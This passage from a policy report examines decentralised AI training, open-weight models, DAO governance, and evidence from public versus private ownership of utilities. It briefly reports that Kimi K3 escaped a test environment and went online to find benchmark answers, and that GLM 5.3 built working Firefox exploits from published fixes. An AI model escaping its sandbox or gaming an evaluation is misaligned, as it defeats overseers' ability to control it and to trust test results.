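2. Each trains its own copy alone for many steps, perhaps 100, and the copies drift apart.
3. Each calculates how far its weights have moved from the shared starting point. It compresses this difference, for example by rounding the numbers or keeping only the largest changes.
4. The participants exchange the compressed differences, average them and use the average to update the shared weights.
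5. Everyone continues from the new shared weights.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines in several countries. Sending every parameter after each step, at four bytes each, would have meant sending 40 gigabytes about every 23 seconds, or 14 gigabits per second. The participants instead sent one byte per parameter every 100 steps. They synchronised once every 38 minutes (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*), so sending one copy of the update required an average of only 35 megabits per second, which a good home connection can manage.

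Training a model across several sites doesn't by itself spread control over it. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and still made every decision. Kryś and colleagues call this kind of training "distributed". They reserve "decentralised" for training on machines contributed by a community, with no central coordinator, and note that no project had fully achieved this by mid-2025.

### The runs so far

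The compute figures below come from the same formula as the estimate for Apertus.

| Run | Model and data | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Weaker than other models of its size |
| Consilience (Nous Research, begun 2025) | 40 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens planned | 4.8 × 10²⁴ if completed | No final result at launch |
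| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion parameters, about 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | About level with Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023 |

Contributors could join the training of Covenant-72B over the internet without anyone's approval, which is impressive engineering. But the model used only about a thirteenth of the compute that went into Apertus. Grok 4, a frontier model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is commonly estimated to have used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. All the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, could have matched Covenant-72B's total in about 12 minutes.

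Volunteers could in principle supply much more computing power. Folding@home, which used people's home computers to simulate proteins, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and passed 10¹⁸ operations per second. AI training is a different kind of work, so this speed would not carry over directly. Even at that speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 16 years.

Most volunteers also lack the memory to take part. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a full copy of a 72-billion-parameter model needs more than 1.1 terabytes. Covenant's contributors each used a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which few individuals own. Splitting the model between participants would reduce the memory each one needs, but they would have to exchange data much more often.

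Prime Intellect built its later models on other companies' models. In 2025 it made INTELLECT-2 by giving an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters further training, using a decentralised method. Later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the original model, though Kryś and colleagues caution that the decentralised method may not be the cause. For INTELLECT-3, later that year, Prime Intellect started from weights that China's Z.ai had published and used 512 chips in a single cluster.

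### Who decides in a shared project

Someone has to choose the data, the size of the model and when to stop training. For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect made those decisions. People who lent machines did not get votes in proportion to the chips they supplied. They could withdraw their machines, but the network was built to carry on when some left, so a single withdrawal put little pressure on Prime Intellect.

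The coordinators also have investors. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the main start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. A few shareholders may therefore still control a training run that uses hundreds of owners' machines.

Some projects want to replace the company with a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote using digital tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains that most DAOs give one vote per token rather than per person. A member submits a proposal, token holders vote, and software can carry out the result automatically. To save on fees, many DAOs vote on an ordinary website instead, and someone then has to choose to carry out the result. Even with automatic software, a vote to retrain a model would depend on people with chips choosing to do the training.

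A small share of holders tends to own most of the tokens. Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchains, examined ten large DAOs in 2022 and found that fewer than 1 percent of holders had 90 percent of the voting power. The count is imperfect, since one person can use several accounts and an exchange can hold tokens for many customers. Low turnout concentrates power further. If early investors own 20 percent of the tokens and vote all of them, while the other holders vote only a tenth of theirs, the investors cast 20 of every 28 votes, or 71 percent.

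Covenant trained its model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in tokens. In April 2026, a month after announcing the model, Covenant left the network and accused one of Bittensor's founders of keeping effective control of it. The founder denied this.

### Protection from being cut off

People who depend on a closed model can lose it, or get a worse version without knowing. In its documentation for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, Anthropic disclosed hidden limits on work that might help competitors. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic said it would make the model less effective at tasks such as designing AI chips or building systems for large training runs. It would do this without telling users, by changing their prompts or adjusting the model itself. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

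Many researchers were furious. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Will Brown of Prime Intellect thought Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to visibly redirect flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for gaps.

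Anthropic dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction. In its *System Card* (2026), it says it fears speeding up other developers whose systems would be as risky as its own but lack comparable safeguards. That worry is reasonable, but the restriction also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that a company that wants to slow AI down should stop using its best model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. He thought this would keep the frontier from advancing, though a competitor could use the model to build a better one. It would at least stop the leader from using its own model to extend its lead. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects less to what Anthropic chose than to its assumption that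 it was entitled to make that choice. He calls for a research commons with frontier-scale compute, though he accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories.

Moonshot can't weaken a copy of K3.1 Pro that a researcher already has. By Raschka's measure, someone who lost access to every closed model would fall about three months behind. The researcher could also keep using the copy if a government had a closed model withdrawn, which the restriction on Fable 5 showed could happen.

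This protection is weaker for people who use an open model through a cloud company, which can alter or withdraw the copy it runs. It also covers only models that have already been released. If Moonshot stopped publishing models, by choice or because the Chinese government told it to, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind every month. In June, Anthropic's critics got the secrecy removed by complaining publicly, without having to switch to an open model.

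### Misuse that nobody can stop

Open weights also protect criminals from being blocked by a model's developer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the fix can become public before users receive the update. GLM 5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model could look for customers doing this and block them, but Z.ai cannot block people who run their own copies.

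Moonshot replies that open models also help defenders, particularly organisations with old software that nobody else examines. That benefit is real but depends on defenders acting in time. In the Firefox case, the fix already existed, but users were exposed because they had not yet received it.

A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model after release can correct the model on its own servers and publish a new version, but it can't make anyone replace the old one. Kimi K3 showed such a fault in August, when it escaped from a test environment and went online to find the answers to a benchmark.

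The authorities can still intervene through compute. Even in compressed form, K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). It needs at least 18 H100 chips to hold it, so most users will have to rent them, and a cloud company can cut off a customer it catches misusing the model. Catching that customer is harder, because at $2 to $3 per chip-hour, an order for 18 chips costs only $36 to $54 an hour and would hardly stand out.

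Decentralised methods could weaken even this check. Kryś and colleagues warn that if participants coordinated directly with each other, no company or server could switch the system off. Someone could also split a large training run among several cloud companies, so that none of them saw enough to report it. Rules that apply only above a set amount of compute, such as the 10²⁷ operations in Forethought's draft treaty, would be easier to evade.

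For now, published weights are a more pressing danger than decentralised training, because K3.1 Pro is close to the frontier and the known decentralised runs are far from it. The case for publishing is strongest when similar models are already available and defenders have had time to prepare, and weakest when a model has a new and dangerous ability. In that case, a few months of restricted access might let defenders repair the worst flaws before the weights are published.

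### Who sets the limits

In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw quotes at length from an essay by Alex Chalmers, who argues that decentralisation works only inside a framework that coordinates local groups, sets boundaries and intervenes when something goes wrong. Chalmers would let professional bodies, universities and open-source communities govern how people use AI in their own fields. But he thinks the security of frontier weights and the thresholds for dangerous abilities need a state, or several acting together. He also doubts community-run projects will ever match the leading laboratories.

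Chalmers's argument applies well to published weights. A hospital can set rules for its own copy of a model, but it can't protect itself from other people's copies. Any limit has to apply before publication and to every developer, or users will download the model that the least careful developer released. Moonshot set its own limit and used its own test, and no outside body is known to have had to agree.

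Supporters of openness have good reason to be wary of giving an authority the power to forbid releases, because it could misuse that power, as a President could under the bills before Congress. Limiting the power to a short list of dangerous abilities, with outside tests for each, would reduce that risk. But a rule in one country would not bind developers in another, and foreign models already reach American users, as K3.1 Pro did from Beijing.

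### Free weights and scarce compute

Two organisations with the same weights can have very different amounts of power. If one compressed copy of K3.1 Pro needs 18 H100s, a university with 180 of them can hold ten copies. Google, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, could hold nearly 280,000. As models do more of the work of programmers and researchers, an organisation that can run more copies has, in effect, a larger workforce.

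Most other users will depend on companies that own chips. Seven were soon offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, mostly at the same price. That gives customers a choice of supplier, which they don't have when a developer keeps its model's weights private. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Huawei has also adapted its software to run K3.1 Pro on its own chips, so users don't have to rely on Nvidia.

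Better methods for decentralised training won't necessarily close the gap either. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any useful method and apply it to far more chips. Compute also limits who can improve a published model. Moonshot turned K3 into K3.1 Pro mainly by using much more compute in its later training. Anyone could have downloaded K3 and tried the same, but people without that much compute had to wait for Moonshot.

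## Public and private utilities: what ownership did to safety

Many supporters of public ownership expect a public owner to take fewer risks with AI than a private one. No state has owned a frontier developer, so nobody can check this directly. But public and private owners in the United States have run power plants, hospitals and water systems under the same federal laws for decades, and researchers have compared how often each group breaks those laws.

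### Who breaks the rules more often

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) examined compliance with the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. The Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water systems, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89 percent of these systems.

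The comparison allows for differences in state, year, the facilities and their past violations, and the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county.

| Measure | Public owners compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act in a year | 9% more likely |
| Serious, often persistent breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water systems | 14% more |
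| Testing and reporting violations at water systems | 29% more |
| Financial penalty after a Clean Air Act breach | About 20% less likely |

The gaps are smaller than these percentages suggest. A public water system commits 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private one, or one extra violation every 50 years. The evidence that regulators punish public utilities more lightly is mixed. They took formal action against public water systems slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in air pollution violations was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro widened the sample to every kind of large facility.

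They attribute the pattern to politics. A private company can usually pass the price of a new filter on to its customers, whereas the manager of a public plant has to persuade elected officials to raise charges or taxes. Penalties also work less well against public bodies, because taxpayers end up paying the fines and a regulator such as the Environmental Protection Agency can't credibly threaten to close a public body such as the US Navy.

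A public body may also have political allies who can change the law. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, spent years resisting environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, and Congress exempted the dam the following year.

### Later studies of water and sewage

Fu, Liu and Swallow's *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* used more than 2 million violation records and found that public water systems broke more health rules, but private ones broke more testing and reporting rules, the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro found. Konisky and Teodoro left out small systems, which may explain part of the difference. *Approximating Community Water System Service Areas* found that private systems in Virginia, which tend to be very small, were 90 percent more likely than public ones to commit testing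 and reporting violations, but that ownership made no significant difference to health violations.

Many of the private systems that missed a required sample never sent it in later. Fu and colleagues suspect that some private owners skip tests to avoid finding contamination that would be expensive to fix. If they are right, private systems' good health record is partly due to missing tests.

*Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024) avoids much of this problem by measuring the contaminants themselves. In four states, the study follows town water systems that private companies bought and compares them with similar systems that towns kept. After a sale, violations fell by about 1.4, a large drop compared with the sample average of 1.17. An index of regulated contaminants fell by 20 percent, and an index of contaminants that threaten health immediately fell by 30 percent.

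This is the best evidence here that a change from public to private ownership can improve safety, but the profit motive may not be the main cause. State regulators let these companies earn a return on the money they invest, which gives the companies a reason to replace old equipment. They are also often larger than a town's water department and employ more specialists. They tend to charge more, and a town willing to raise its prices as much might have achieved similar results.

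Wastewater regulation provides some evidence for the other side. KU Institute for Policy & Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises a study by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson of 2,515 facilities that discharge wastewater. Public facilities committed fewer violations after regulators penalised them, but penalties had no detectable effect on private ones. Municipal sewage works exceeded pollution limits more often than private facilities, perhaps for reasons beyond their managers' control, but were better at reporting. Other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, exceeded the limits less often than private ones.

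Whether public or private utilities are safer, and by how much, therefore depends on the industry and on what researchers count. None of these studies supports assuming that public owners are safer in general.

### Reactors under competition

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities, most of them private, owned every American power reactor. Regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. When many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which sold power at market prices. The sales mostly replaced one kind of private owner with another, so they show how competition affected safety but not how state ownership would have affected it.

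Reactors were becoming safer everywhere during this period. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted about 50 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 2007, compared with more than 500 in 1985. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) therefore compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't. Fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and malfunctions that caused sudden power changes all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Another study found that the sold reactors also generated considerably more electricity.

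Hausman thinks profit encouraged safety here. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of money each day it stands idle. A regulated utility could recover more of its costs whether or not the reactor ran. But this incentive works only if a strict regulator can shut unsafe plants, and it weakens when a plant is about to close permanently.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Competition apparently did no measurable harm, but the evidence that it improved safety is weak. None of these measures directly captures the risk of a catastrophe.

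### What a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why private ownership might improve quality in one industry and damage it in another. In their model, the owner has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A prison manager, for example, can work on cutting costs or on improving the service. Some cost cuts, such as hiring less experienced guards, lower quality without breaking the contract.

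A private owner can make such a cut without approval and keep the savings, while the public bears the damage. The owner has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and in the model gets half its value. A public manager needs official approval for both cuts and improvements, so officials can weigh the damage before agreeing to a cut. But the public manager gets less for a good idea, because the government can hire a replacement and still use part of it.

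The table shows when each manager stops adding effort. *c* is the money saved, *b* is the damage to quality and *q* is the value of improvements. A prime (′) marks the change in each from one more dollar of effort. λ is the fraction of an idea's value that the government can't get without the public manager.

| | Stops cutting costs when | Stops improving quality when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | q′ = 1 |
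| Private owner | c′ = 1 | q′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | λ(c′ − b′)/2 = 1 | λq′/2 = 1 |

In this model, the private owner ignores the damage to quality when cutting costs, and so cuts too much. The public manager does too little to cut costs or improve quality. Private provision is always cheaper, but its quality can be higher or lower. Private provision works best when cost cuts do little damage. Public provision works best when the damage cancels most of the savings and either improvements matter little or public staff have good reasons to make them.

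Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another kind of incomplete contract, so the argument also applies to a private AI developer under safety rules. Suppose, using invented figures, the rules require a fixed set of tests. The developer also runs open-ended testing, in which specialists look for dangers that nobody has listed. Dropping that work would save $100 million but add $300 million in expected harm to the public, and officials would find out too late to prevent it. The head of the laboratory could also develop a better way to monitor the model. This would cost $20 million in effort and be worth $60 million to the government.

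A private owner would drop the testing and keep the $100 million. The owner would also develop the monitoring method, because half its value is $30 million, which is more than the effort costs. A public manager would need permission to drop the testing, and careful officials would refuse. If λ is 0.6, the manager's reward for the monitoring method is half of $36 million, or $18 million. That is less than the effort costs, so the manager wouldn't develop it.

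| | Private developer | Public laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended testing | Dropped, at a net loss to society of $200 million | Kept |
| Monitoring method | Developed, at a net gain of $40 million | Not developed |
| Total for society | −$160 million | 0 |

If the rules also required the open-ended testing and inspectors could tell whether specialists had done it properly, the private developer would come out $40 million ahead. The example is harsher than the original model, which assumes that damage never exceeds savings.

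Hart and colleagues argue that private production suits weapons, because a government can specify how a missile must perform and innovation matters a great deal. They think it suits maximum-security prisons badly, because no contract can spell out when guards may use force. AI resembles both cases, since a contract can set a minimum score on a programming test, but it is much harder to specify how thoroughly a developer should look for an unknown danger.

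They also use the theory to explain why states keep nuclear weapons in public hands. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss the general at once, but it could act against a private contractor only after the contractor broke the contract, which might be too late. The same reasoning favours public custody of a model that could do similar damage, if the people who can dismiss its custodians are trustworthy.

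### Profit, politics and self-regulation

The profit motive can lead an owner to operate more safely when accidents interrupt sales, as they do at a reactor, or when regulators reward investment in better equipment. It does harm when an owner can save money by skipping a test and others bear the consequences.

Public owners face political pressure instead. They may postpone repairs to avoid raising prices before an election, or ask sympathetic legislators for an exemption. In the invented example, the public laboratory continues its testing only because officials value safety more than the savings. A minister who had promised to launch the model by a certain date might tell the laboratory to drop the testing.

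It is also dangerous for the body that owns or promotes an industry to regulate it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) history of its early years, a 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to write the rules protecting the public from radiation. In 1974, Congress split these roles for civilian reactors, giving development to one agency and safety to the new NRC (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*).

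The NRC did not license the government's nuclear weapons plants. The Energy Department owned them, set their production targets and supervised their safety. Rockwell, a private contractor, ran one of them, Rocky Flats near Denver, which made plutonium parts for bombs. In June 1989 the FBI raided the plant over suspected environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no one at the Energy Department.

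The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside body, began overseeing these plants in late 1989 (Blaine, 2019, *Oversight of Worker Safety by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). It can inspect them and make recommendations, which the energy secretary can reject. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, the board therefore advises but does not have control.

Self-regulation at the weapons plants is a warning, but the industry was secret and under wartime and Cold War pressure, and there were no private bomb factories to compare it with. There is better evidence that careful regulation helps, whoever the owner is. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events. The relationship held after many adjustments, though the reactors with slower reviews may still have differed in other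 ways.

A government that owned shares in AI companies could formally separate its roles as owner and regulator. Under the Sanders bill, the Treasury would hold the public's shares, while the regulators proposed in other bills would be part of the Commerce Department, but both departments answer to the President.

### How far the evidence carries to AI

Unlike AI developers, reactor owners don't race each other to build something far more powerful. A plant that closes for a month of repairs loses that month's income, but its customers still have electricity, whereas an AI developer that pauses for a month may lose its customers and its lead. Reactor owners also have a strong reason to help each other, since one serious accident could turn the public against all of them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up a joint organisation to inspect one another's plants. AI companies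 have less reason to share a safety method if it also helps a competitor sell a better model.

The link between safety and income is weaker for AI too. A fault that shuts down a reactor costs its owner money immediately, but a model with dangerous hacking skills can keep bringing in revenue. Dubin and Rothwell point out in *Preparing for the Improbable* that the accident at Three Mile Island may have cost the plant's owner more than it cost the public, whereas Chernobyl did enormous damage outside the plant. An owner who can lose no more than the company is worth has too little reason to prevent a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. A state has more to lose, but Soviet state ownership did not prevent the accident at Chernobyl.

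A public owner may also have less reason to make AI safe than to make water safe. People who drink bad water from a town's system can usually vote against the town's leaders, but much of the harm from an American AI project could fall on foreigners, who cannot vote in US elections.

In Sorensen Montoya's sample, water systems returned to compliance after 90 percent of violations, typically in about a year. The theft of a model's weights cannot be undone. An owner that commits slightly fewer small violations each year might still be more likely to allow an irreversible one.

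Most of these studies also measure whether owners obeyed written rules. American water systems must meet standards for more than 90 contaminants, and a contract can specify standards like these. Frontier AI has few comparable standards, so a private developer could obey every rule and still cut the safety work that matters most. The water studies can't show how large that problem would be.

Konisky and Teodoro's findings on enforcement probably apply most directly to a single state-run AGI project. If there were five private developers, a regulator could suspend one and customers could use the other four. If the government had only one project and believed it was racing China, closing it would not be a realistic option.
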